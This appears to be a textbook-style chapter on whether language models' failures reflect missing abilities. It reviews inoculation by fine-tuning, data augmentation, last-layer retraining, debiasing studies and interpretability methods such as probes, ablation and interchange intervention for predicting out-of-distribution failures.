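Another way to test whether an ability is missing is to try to repair the failure with a little training. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed one such test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took a model that scored well on its original test set and badly on a challenge set, fine-tuned it on a small number of challenge examples, and tested it again on held-out examples from both sets. The table gives the three outcomes they distinguish.

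| Outcome | Original score | Challenge score | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a more basic weakness |
| 3 | Falls | May rise or not | The two datasets conflict, for example in their label frequencies or artefacts |

A few hundred examples are presumably too few to teach a complex ability from nothing. If they repair the failure, the model probably already had most of that ability.

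Liu and colleagues tried the method on NLI challenge sets built by editing MultiNLI items. One set added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers its word overlap with the premise, and another added a negation, "and false is not true". ESIM, one of the models later tested on HANS, closed more than 90% of the gap on both sets after training on 100 examples and kept its original score (Outcome 1). The set with spelling errors gave Outcome 2. Adding a network that reads words letter by letter barely changed the result, so ESIM's lack of representations for misspelled words wasn't the only cause.

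These results support narrower conclusions than the table suggests. Every hypothesis in the first two sets ends in the same phrase, so a model could learn to ignore that phrase and still rely on overlap or negation elsewhere. Liu and colleagues stopped training when the score on the original task had not improved for five passes through the data, so Outcome 2 could also mean that the model needed longer to learn the spelling items.

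The repair on their numerical reasoning set probably didn't reveal any hidden ability. ESIM closed the entire gap after 100 examples, but so few seem unlikely to teach algebra. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80%. For instance, 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those were neutral. ESIM's score on ordinary MultiNLI items also fell substantially (Outcome 3), which is consistent with it having learned rules that hold only in the challenge set.

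Two question-answering models improved in a similar way on passages with a misleading extra sentence. Fine-tuning on about 400 examples closed more than 60% of one model's gap but lowered its score on ordinary passages. The misleading sentence always came last, so the models could have learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the risk that fine-tuning fits a model to artefacts of the challenge set.

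The trade-off also occurred with a stronger model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of a table-reasoning task. The model's scores improved on altered examples but fell on the original test sets.

### Teaching BERT that word order matters

McCoy and colleagues, who built HANS, tried a much larger repair by adding 30,000 new HANS-like items, covering all 30 templates, to the MultiNLI training data. BERT, ESIM and SPINN then did very well on HANS. DA still failed where word order mattered, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. DA's failure is a clear case of a missing ability, because the model receives no information about word order and training cannot supply it.

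BERT's success was less informative because it could have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some templates out of the training data and tested BERT on them. It did well on new items with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably" at the start of the sentence, but failed completely on entailed passives. The training also improved its performance on the separate dataset of comparisons like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", and the gain was large for short sentences but modest for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so although BERT had learned something that carried over to a new construction, its success still depended partly on a superficial resemblance in length.

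*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) adds training examples to test two explanations of BERT's failure. Under the *Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis*, pretrained BERT doesn't represent the necessary syntax. Under the *Missed Connection Hypothesis*, BERT does represent it, but MultiNLI contains too few examples showing that syntax matters for inference. The second hypothesis predicts that a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others.

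Their best method took a MultiNLI hypothesis as the premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each amount. With the largest set, average accuracy on the lexical overlap items in HANS whose correct label is non-entailment rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

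The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on some of the non-entailment constructions. The third column gives the results of the 100 ordinary BERT runs used as a baseline.

| Non-entailment construction | Word order in the hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Changed | 19 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | Changed | 41 | 89 |
| Relative clause | Changed | 33 | 83 |
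| Passive | Kept | 1 | 13 |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned", so "The managers heard the secretary" | Kept | 2 | 50 |

Min and colleagues take the improvement on constructions other than passives as support for the Missed Connection Hypothesis. They think the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may be right for passives.

But a new shortcut would explain much of the same pattern. BERT could have learned from the added pairs to answer "non-entailment" when two sentences have the same words in a different order. This rule would work on the first three constructions in the table and fail on the passives, where the hypothesis keeps the premise's order. It can't be the full explanation, because it wouldn't account for the improvement in the last row.

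Entailed passives would separate the two explanations. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", although the order of the nouns changes. A model using syntax should accept this inference, and a model using the new shortcut should reject it. Min and colleagues report that accuracy fell on the lexical-overlap entailment items as a group, but this could come from the new shortcut or from a weaker general bias towards "entailment".

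Their control experiments rule out some simpler explanations. Adding pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels didn't help, so BERT needed more than exposure to odd word orders. Adding passives was much less effective than swapping subjects and objects, and left accuracy on HANS's non-entailed passives at 1%, so the kind of example added mattered more than its resemblance to the test items.

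### Retraining only the last layer

Fine-tuning the whole network can change what it represents, so success afterwards may reflect an ability the network already had or one it gained during fine-tuning. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer, which scores each answer with a weighted sum of the features it receives from the rest of the network.

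Take a simplified NLI model with two features. The first, c, is 1 if the hypothesis really contradicts the premise and −1 if it doesn't. The second, s, is 1 if the hypothesis has a negation word and −1 if it doesn't. The model answers "contradiction" when

$$w_c c + w_s s > 0.$$

With weights of 1 and 2, the model is right whenever the two features agree. For a negated hypothesis that doesn't contradict the premise, the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, so the model wrongly answers "contradiction". Changing the weights to 2 and 0.5 makes the sum −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the model answers correctly. The model already had the necessary information but gave it too little weight.

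The method trains the network normally, then replaces its last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained image classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, with every waterbird in front of water and every landbird in front of land. On birds with mismatched backgrounds, accuracy was as low as 38.4%. The same classifier reached 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, nearly as good as a classifier trained without backgrounds, so it had learned to recognise the birds even though the background overrode this in its predictions.

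For text, they fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments. They grouped the MultiNLI test items by label and whether they contained negation words, and the CivilComments test items by label and whether they mentioned people such as Muslims or women. The table gives the accuracy on the model's worst group and the average accuracy, in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
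|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| BERT with a new last layer | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Whole network trained to do well on the worst group | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

On MultiNLI, the new last layer produced roughly three quarters of the gain from training the whole network differently, and on CivilComments it produced all of it. Much of the information needed for the difficult groups was therefore already in BERT's features.

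Some of the gain may come from changing how often the model gives each answer. The new layer was trained on equal numbers of examples from each group, so the labels were roughly balanced. If toxic comments are rare in the original training data, a layer trained on balanced data will answer "toxic" more often. That would improve accuracy on toxic comments and lower average accuracy, even if the layer used the features no better.

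It is also debatable whether a network with a readable feature already has the ability. The new layer uses new labelled data to learn which features matter, something the original model hadn't learned. But that is much less to learn than how to recognise the features. The method also doesn't always work. In artificial images that paired an easy digit with a much harder picture of a car or truck, the researchers couldn't recover the harder feature well when the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training.

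Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that a model can still rely on a shortcut after last-layer retraining. In their photographs of skin lesions, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64% to 86%. But some of the features the new layer used responded to both lesions and patches, and retraining the last layer can only reweight each feature as a whole.

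The repair may also have introduced a new shortcut. Afterwards, accuracy was 99% on malignant lesions with a patch, 13 points higher than on those without, although a patch should add no information about the lesion. Le and colleagues had no real photographs of malignant lesions with patches, so they pasted patches onto some of the photographs for both the repair and the test. The new layer may have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer.

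A model may also favour the right answer internally and then give the wrong one. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which diseases appeared in hospital discharge summaries. Changing one word for the patient's gender altered its answers in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to all 16 diseases. They then used the activations at each layer to estimate which answer the model favoured. In one common pattern, the preference grew stronger from layer to layer. For most of the wrong answers with this pattern, the model had favoured the right answer internally.

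Sakib and colleagues used these patterns to decide when to strengthen or oppose the model's preference, without further training. This corrected 17.7% of the errors and turned 1.3% of the correct answers into errors. Some of the model's errors were therefore failures to express an answer it already favoured. The remaining errors, more than 80% of the total, may have had other causes.

### Shortcuts that debiasing leaves readable

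A repaired model can stop making the errors a shortcut causes and still encode the feature behind that shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the feature usually became easier to read from the model's activations after the repair.

The methods they tested first train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, then use it to reduce the influence of examples that the shortcut can solve. One of them, *debiased focal loss*, minimises

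$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_{b,i})^{\gamma}\log p_{m,i},$$

where N is the number of examples and p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. An example where it gives the right answer only 30% has a weight of 0.49, so it counts 49 times as much.

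Mendelson and Belinkov trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. They measured how much the activations let a probe compress this information, so a higher score means the overlap is easier to extract. The score was 1.9 for pretrained BERT and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI. All eight debiasing methods raised it further, to between 3.6 and 4.9. The methods also raised accuracy on HANS's non-entailment lexical-overlap items, from 38.9% to between 53.2% and 75.3%.

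Increasing the strength of one method, γ, from 1 to 4 made overlap steadily easier to read. Across three datasets and several shortcuts, the models that improved most on challenge sets also tended to have the most readable shortcut features. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI, where the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation uses only six to eight models, and none of the seven would be statistically significant on its own. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is better evidence, although on SNLI overlap was slightly harder to read in two of the seven debiased models than in the ordinary one.

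A possible reason is that a model has to detect overlapping pairs to treat them differently. Joshi and colleagues' estimates suggest that overlap is also relevant to the correct answer in NLI, so a good model shouldn't discard it. Finding a readable feature therefore doesn't show that the model still follows the shortcut. The feature may also remain after the challenge score improves, and further training could make the model rely on it again.

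### Training that changes which behaviour appears

Training can also hide an ability that the model still has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model like this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, answering multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Each character began their responses by giving their name, so the researchers could see which one the model was imitating.

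After this stage, the model imitated Alice and Bob about equally often and got 40% of the questions right under either label. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. The model then imitated Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell to zero. Rewarding correct answers to B questions instead had the opposite effect.

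The underlying questions were the same, so the score of zero can't mean that the model had lost the knowledge to answer them. Changing one letter in the label restored the correct answers. A researcher who tested the model only on questions labelled B would have found no sign that it still had this knowledge.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with an idealised model. Let a *policy* be a way of responding to prompts, and suppose the model's output is a weighted mixture of fixed policies,

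$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x), \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, the mixture earns r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Gradient ascent then changes each parameter ηᵢ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Policies that get more reward than average gain weight, and in the long run all the weight goes to those with the highest reward. Suppose Alice gets a reward of 0.6 on A questions, Bob gets 0, and each starts with a weight of one half. The average is 0.3, so Alice's parameter initially rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The reward doesn't depend on how Alice handles B questions, so nothing in training discourages her from refusing them.

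The same thing happened with larger models, up to Gemma 3 27B. In another version, the questions had years instead of letters, and each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Rewarding correct answers to questions from 2025 made the model answer those, but it still refused many from 2026. Training on questions from 2026 fixed that too, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

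These models show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers deliberately trained the refusals into the model before reinforcement learning began, and the labels made it trivial to tell the two kinds of question apart. They also tried more natural versions, such as using two question datasets instead of labels, and policies that reasoned in English or Chinese instead of giving a name. The main pattern remained when they made one change at a time, but they found it hard to combine the changes in one experiment.

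## Looking inside the model to predict its failures

Two models can get the same results on every test a researcher has and still fail on different new inputs. The cause of this difference must already be in their parameters, so researchers may be able to find it before the new inputs arrive. They have several techniques for examining a model's internal computation, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

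### Probes, ablation and interchange intervention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates that list layer by layer. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. For each token, a head gives the tokens it can draw on weights that add up to 1, and copies more from those with larger weights. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and is made up of units called *neurons*.

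In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete problems like "226 − 68 =". They trained *probes*, each using only the activations at one layer and one token, to pick the answer from 1,000 possible numbers. The probes succeeded only at the last token, the equals sign, and only from layer 16, about halfway through the model, so the answer is present in the activations from that point.

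A probe can find information in a model's activations, but it can't show that the model uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

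*Ablation* tests whether a component matters by disabling it. Researchers set its activations to zero or, more often, replace them with their average over many inputs, then check how the model's answers change. If accuracy falls, the component contributed to the answers in some way. If accuracy doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated.

An *interchange intervention* copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Nikankin and colleagues call this activation patching. For example, they saved a component's activations while the model processed "21 + 17 =" and inserted them while it processed "226 − 68 =". If this makes 38 more probable and 158 less probable, the component carries information that helps determine the answer.

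The method is more informative when researchers have a hypothesis about what the value represents. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and we suspect that certain activations hold the sum of the first two. We run it on 1 + 2 + 4 and on 5 + 3 + 6, then copy those activations from the second run into the first. If we are right, the model should now compute 8 + 4 and answer 12, which is not the answer to either problem. The share of such predictions that are correct is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

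The value may occupy only some directions in the space of activations. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the new activations are

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}.$$

The first term keeps everything in the original run except the suspected value, and the second adds that value from the other run.

| Technique | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
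|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablation | The component affects the answers on the tested inputs | What the component computes |
| Interchange intervention | The copied activations play the suspected role on the tested inputs | Whether they play it on other inputs |

### A core of heuristic heads in BERT

BERT models with equal MultiNLI scores can differ widely on HANS, which tests whether NLI models rely on word overlap. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found the same kind of variation inside a single fine-tuned BERT. They searched 12 times, with different random seeds, for *subnetworks* (versions of the model with some attention heads removed) that still gave nearly the same answers on MultiNLI as the full model.

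With half of the components removed, every subnetwork stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on one set of HANS conditionals ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that did best on these conditionals scored 19.5% on sentences with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% on the conditionals and 41.4% on the swapped sentences. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MultiNLI but got almost all the non-entailment items in HANS wrong. Someone who prunes a model to save computing power and checks only its in-distribution accuracy could easily miss this loss.

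One possible explanation is that the model contains separate subnetworks for the heuristic and the better rule, and that training eventually selects one of them. Researchers have explained sudden generalisation on small artificial tasks this way. If this is right, the subnetworks should share few attention heads, and the model should need fewer components once it generalises.

Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite on both counts. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in all the subnetworks, including those that didn't generalise at all. Twelve random subnetworks of the sparser kind would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. The nine heads were also in the subnetworks from early in fine-tuning, before HANS accuracy began to rise. As it rose, the smallest subnetwork that could match the model on HANS grew.

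They call these nine heads the *heuristic core*. Four of them give most of their weight to words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. In their account, BERT first learns simple features such as overlap and later adds heads that use those features to compute something more complex.

Removing heads from the full model provides some evidence for this. The table shows accuracy in percent, and all four HANS columns contain only non-entailment items.

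| Heads removed | MultiNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Conditional with "if" | Clause after "believed that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Head 10 in layer 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three core heads, including head 0 in layer 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

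Removing the attention heads thought to rely on heuristics made BERT worse on HANS, so deleting them doesn't make it robust. This fits Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that debiased models still encode word overlap.

But the result also raises a problem for the account. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that two of the three removed heads detect word overlap. If the heuristic depended on those heads, removing them should have made the model answer "entailment" less often. Instead, it gave that answer to 96.4% of the swapped sentences. The bias towards "entailment" must therefore have another source, such as the remaining heads or the feed-forward layers, which the pruning never removed. The three heads seem to help the model overcome the heuristic more than they help it follow the heuristic.

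Bhaskar and colleagues also argue that the core heads interact, because removing three together does more damage than the separate losses added up. The joint loss is larger than that sum for swapped sentences (83.1 points against 75.8) but smaller for conditionals (12.9 against 21.1).

They got similar results with RoBERTa and GPT-2, but caution that models with 7 billion or more parameters may learn to generalise differently.

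### Many narrow rules for arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that larger models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by recalling memorised answers or following a general procedure such as adding digits and carrying.

First, they located the components that matter by patching one at a time. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they replaced all other activations with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, on a measure based on the score of the correct answer. Within those feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

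They then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had recognisable patterns. One neuron responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, for example. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_n a_n v_n,$$

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is the fixed list of numbers it adds to the output. Each neuron therefore slightly raises the scores of some answers. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 would together favour 158, 168 and 178, and other rules would have to choose between them.

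An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind of rule. On problems where a rule applies, disabling all of its neurons lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Nikankin and colleagues also tested Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training, using checkpoints its developers had released. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage they tested. The model therefore seems to do arithmetic mainly with these rules from early in training.

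There is strong evidence that specific neurons matter for specific problems, but it is less clear that each neuron implements a separate rule. The researchers chose the kinds of rule by looking at the plots, and counted a neuron as matching a rule if its overlap with the rule's expected pattern was above 60%. They acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model.

Later papers propose more orderly methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues for the one in its title. To see how trigonometry can add numbers, consider a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding numbers means adding angles. A network can do this by multiplying sines and cosines, because

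$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned to add on such a clock, using several circles with different frequencies at once.

The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers, or to answers ending in 8, follows a repeating pattern that sines and cosines can produce. Nikankin and colleagues similarly consider the wave-like features reported in earlier work to be one part of a larger mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a third account, in which language models solve arithmetic digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that read a number like 226 as a single token, and they expect that models that read each digit separately might work differently.

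Their account does not yet predict failures well. They expected the model to fail on problems where few of its rules apply, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed problems. The experiments also used only numbers between 0 and 1,000, so they don't show what happens when a model is given numbers outside the range its rules cover.

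### Checking whether the model computed the right value

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures by finding out how a model solves a task on familiar inputs, then checking whether it solves an unfamiliar one the same way. If the model solves it differently, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

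One of their tasks asks Llama 3 8B Instruct whether an item's price lies in a given range, as in "Does the following item cost between $8 and $15? Item: $5." Earlier research had found that a similar model solves this in two checks:

- P is true if the price is above the lower bound.
- Q is true if the price is below the upper bound.

The answer is "yes" only if both are true. A *high-level causal model* is a simplified description like this one, with a few variables and the relations between them.

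*Counterfactual simulation*, the most successful of their methods, works in these steps:

1. Collect familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Use interchange interventions on these questions to find the activations that hold P and Q. For this task, they were at the price token, in layers 8 to 12.
3. Run the model on an unfamiliar question and save those activations. The question might use pounds instead of dollars: "between £3.50 and £9? Item: £6." Suppose the model answers "yes".
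4. Copy the value of P into the run of a familiar question, such as the one about the $5 item. There P is false and Q is true, so the model normally answers "no". If P was true in the unfamiliar run, the answer should change to "yes".
5. Repeat this with many familiar questions and do the same for Q. The share of answers that come out as predicted is the score.

A high score means the "yes" probably came from the usual checks, and a low score means it probably came from something else. If researchers infer the expected value of P from the model's own answer, as in this example, they don't need to know the correct answer to the new question. But the method then can't detect every error. If the model wrongly computed that P was true and then used that value in the usual way, its wrong answer would get a high score.

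Huang and colleagues compared this with two common ways of predicting whether an answer is correct. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own output. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to separate correct from incorrect answers.

Their measure, *AUC-ROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For each task, the table shows results for one of the two changes they tested. The output probability column shows the best of four variants.

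| Task | Change to the prompt | Probe, ID | Probe, OOD | Output probability, OOD | Counterfactual simulation, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a range? | Different currency | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Which of two names is not repeated? | Chinese names | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? | Examples all from one country | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
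| Multiple-choice exam questions | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods but don't say whether this is relative or in percentage points. The published scores rise from about 0.72 to about 0.86, which fits percentage points.

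The probes did very well on familiar prompts and much worse on new ones. When the researchers reworded the task with the repeated names, the probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444, slightly worse than chance. A probe trained to recognise correct answers can apparently learn its own shortcuts.

Placing the probe on activations known to influence the answer helped only partly. For the change of currency, it raised the score from 0.627 to 0.693, still far below counterfactual simulation. The advantage of counterfactual simulation therefore comes from how it uses the activations as well as where it finds them. It may do better because it reads the copied value in a run where the rest of the computation is known to work.

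A location can also have a strong causal effect but predict correctness poorly. Activations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but some in early layers were exceptions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

The main limitation is that someone has to know the high-level model. This is fairly easy for a price range, but nobody has a complete high-level model for exam questions in law and algebra. For those questions, Huang and colleagues relied only on how the language model selects one of the listed options, and the gain over output probability was small. They hope automated tools will eventually propose high-level models. They also chose prompt changes that noticeably lowered accuracy while keeping the task the same, so the results provide little evidence about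 shifts that make the task itself unclear.

### Counting or nesting brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted failures from internal patterns without first showing that those patterns cause anything. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. The training data fit two rules:

- **Counting:** the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
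- **Nesting:** in addition, no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "((()", but they differ on "))((". In that string, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is −1 after the first symbol, then −2, −1 and 0. The counting rule accepts the string because the final difference is 0, and the nesting rule rejects it because the difference falls below 0 before the end.

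All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings. The out-of-distribution strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were wrongly nested, like "))((". Li and colleagues scored them by the nesting rule, so a model that only compares the two counts gets 0%. On these strings, 66 models scored exactly 0% and about a tenth scored at least 90%.

Another 18 models, all with a single layer, accepted an OOD string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ID strings, because it misclassifies many of them. Many other one-layer models seemed to go through the same stage in training and later leave it. Li and colleagues suspect that an early, crude rule remains in the network, suppressed on familiar inputs and active on unfamiliar ones, but they didn't locate the circuit responsible. Their explanation would fit the idea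 in *The Heuristic Core* that models build on early heuristics instead of replacing them.

They then looked at which positions each attention head attends to at the end of an ID string. Some heads separate the positions where the running total is below 0 from those where it isn't. Only the nesting rule depends on this distinction, not the counting rule, so a model with such a head seems more likely to follow the nesting rule.

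Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head got more than half of the OOD strings right. Of all the models that got more than half right, 68% had the head. The prediction used only ID strings.

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads cause the behaviour by making every head spread its attention evenly. The result depended on what the heads did on OOD strings:

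- *Violation-detecting heads* put more weight on positions where the total is below 0. In models with these heads, the intervention lowered OOD accuracy, as we would expect if the heads help implement the nesting rule.
- *Sign-matching heads* put more weight on those positions only if the total is also below 0 at the end of the string. On OOD strings, which end at 0, they favour the other positions. In models with these heads, the intervention raised OOD accuracy, so the heads had been weakening the rule they were associated with.

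The second result depends on how the researchers classified the heads, which makes it less paradoxical than it sounds. When they classified the heads by their behaviour on ID strings, as they did for the main prediction, the intervention tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings consistently favoured positions below 0 on OOD strings. So the heads whose ID patterns predicted the nesting rule only partly overlap with the heads whose OOD patterns weakened it.

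The intervention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on OOD accuracy. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A weak correlation is partly expected because the ID effects varied so little. Still, a researcher who disabled the heads and tested only ID strings could wrongly conclude that the heads don't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

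They repeated the study with 79 transformers trained to form English questions, a task where a model may move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary. In 59 of the models, at least one attention head put more than a fifth of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. About 76% of these 59 models mostly followed the main-clause rule. The published figures imply that about 8 of the 20 models without such a head did too, so the head is a useful but far from certain sign of which rule a model follows. Disabling these heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and left ID accuracy at 100%.

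### Causes or predictions

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict how it will behave. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers in familiar data may stop doing so when the data change, as happened with their probes.

Li and colleagues reply that an explanation can be valuable if it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, even if it does not identify causes. They point out that other sciences often rely on correlations. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to differences in tolerance of painkillers, although changing someone's hair colour would not change their tolerance. Similarly, an attention pattern could be a side effect of learning the nesting rule and still show that the model has learned it.

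Their own results show a drawback of relying on correlations, which can weaken in unfamiliar models. When they tested on randomly held-out models, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted the nesting rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.85, while a model's depth, width and training settings predicted it with 0.95. When the test models had a combination of depth and training settings that was absent from the predictor's training data, the head's score fell to 0.73 and the settings' score fell to 0.54, close to chance.

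Li and colleagues could measure the correlation between attention patterns and generalisation because they had trained hundreds of similar models and knew which rules to look for. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real models. A developer with one very large model can't measure such a correlation. Causal tests can be done on a single model, although Huang and colleagues' method needs prior knowledge of the task.

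The appropriate standard depends partly on the purpose. An accurate prediction is enough for deciding whether to trust an answer, but a developer who wants to repair a model needs to know what a component does. For example, sign-matching heads tend to occur in models that follow the nesting rule, but a developer who strengthened them for that reason would probably make the model worse at nesting.

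The two studies also disagree less than they first appear to, because both judge an explanation by what it predicts about new inputs. A causal test on ID data alone doesn't meet that standard. Bhaskar and colleagues cite research in which simplified versions of a transformer matched it on ID data but generalised less systematically. An explanation based on a simplified version could therefore pass every ID test and still be wrong about the original model's OOD behaviour.

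The same difficulty affects methods that discover features automatically. *Sparse autoencoders* are networks trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Li and colleagues cite evidence that the features these networks find depend heavily on the data, and that features with a causal effect on one distribution may have none on another. According to Barez and colleagues, one known failure mode of sparse autoencoders is that the features change between random seeds. A researcher who uses such a feature to predict OOD failures therefore has to check that it still means the same thing on OOD data.
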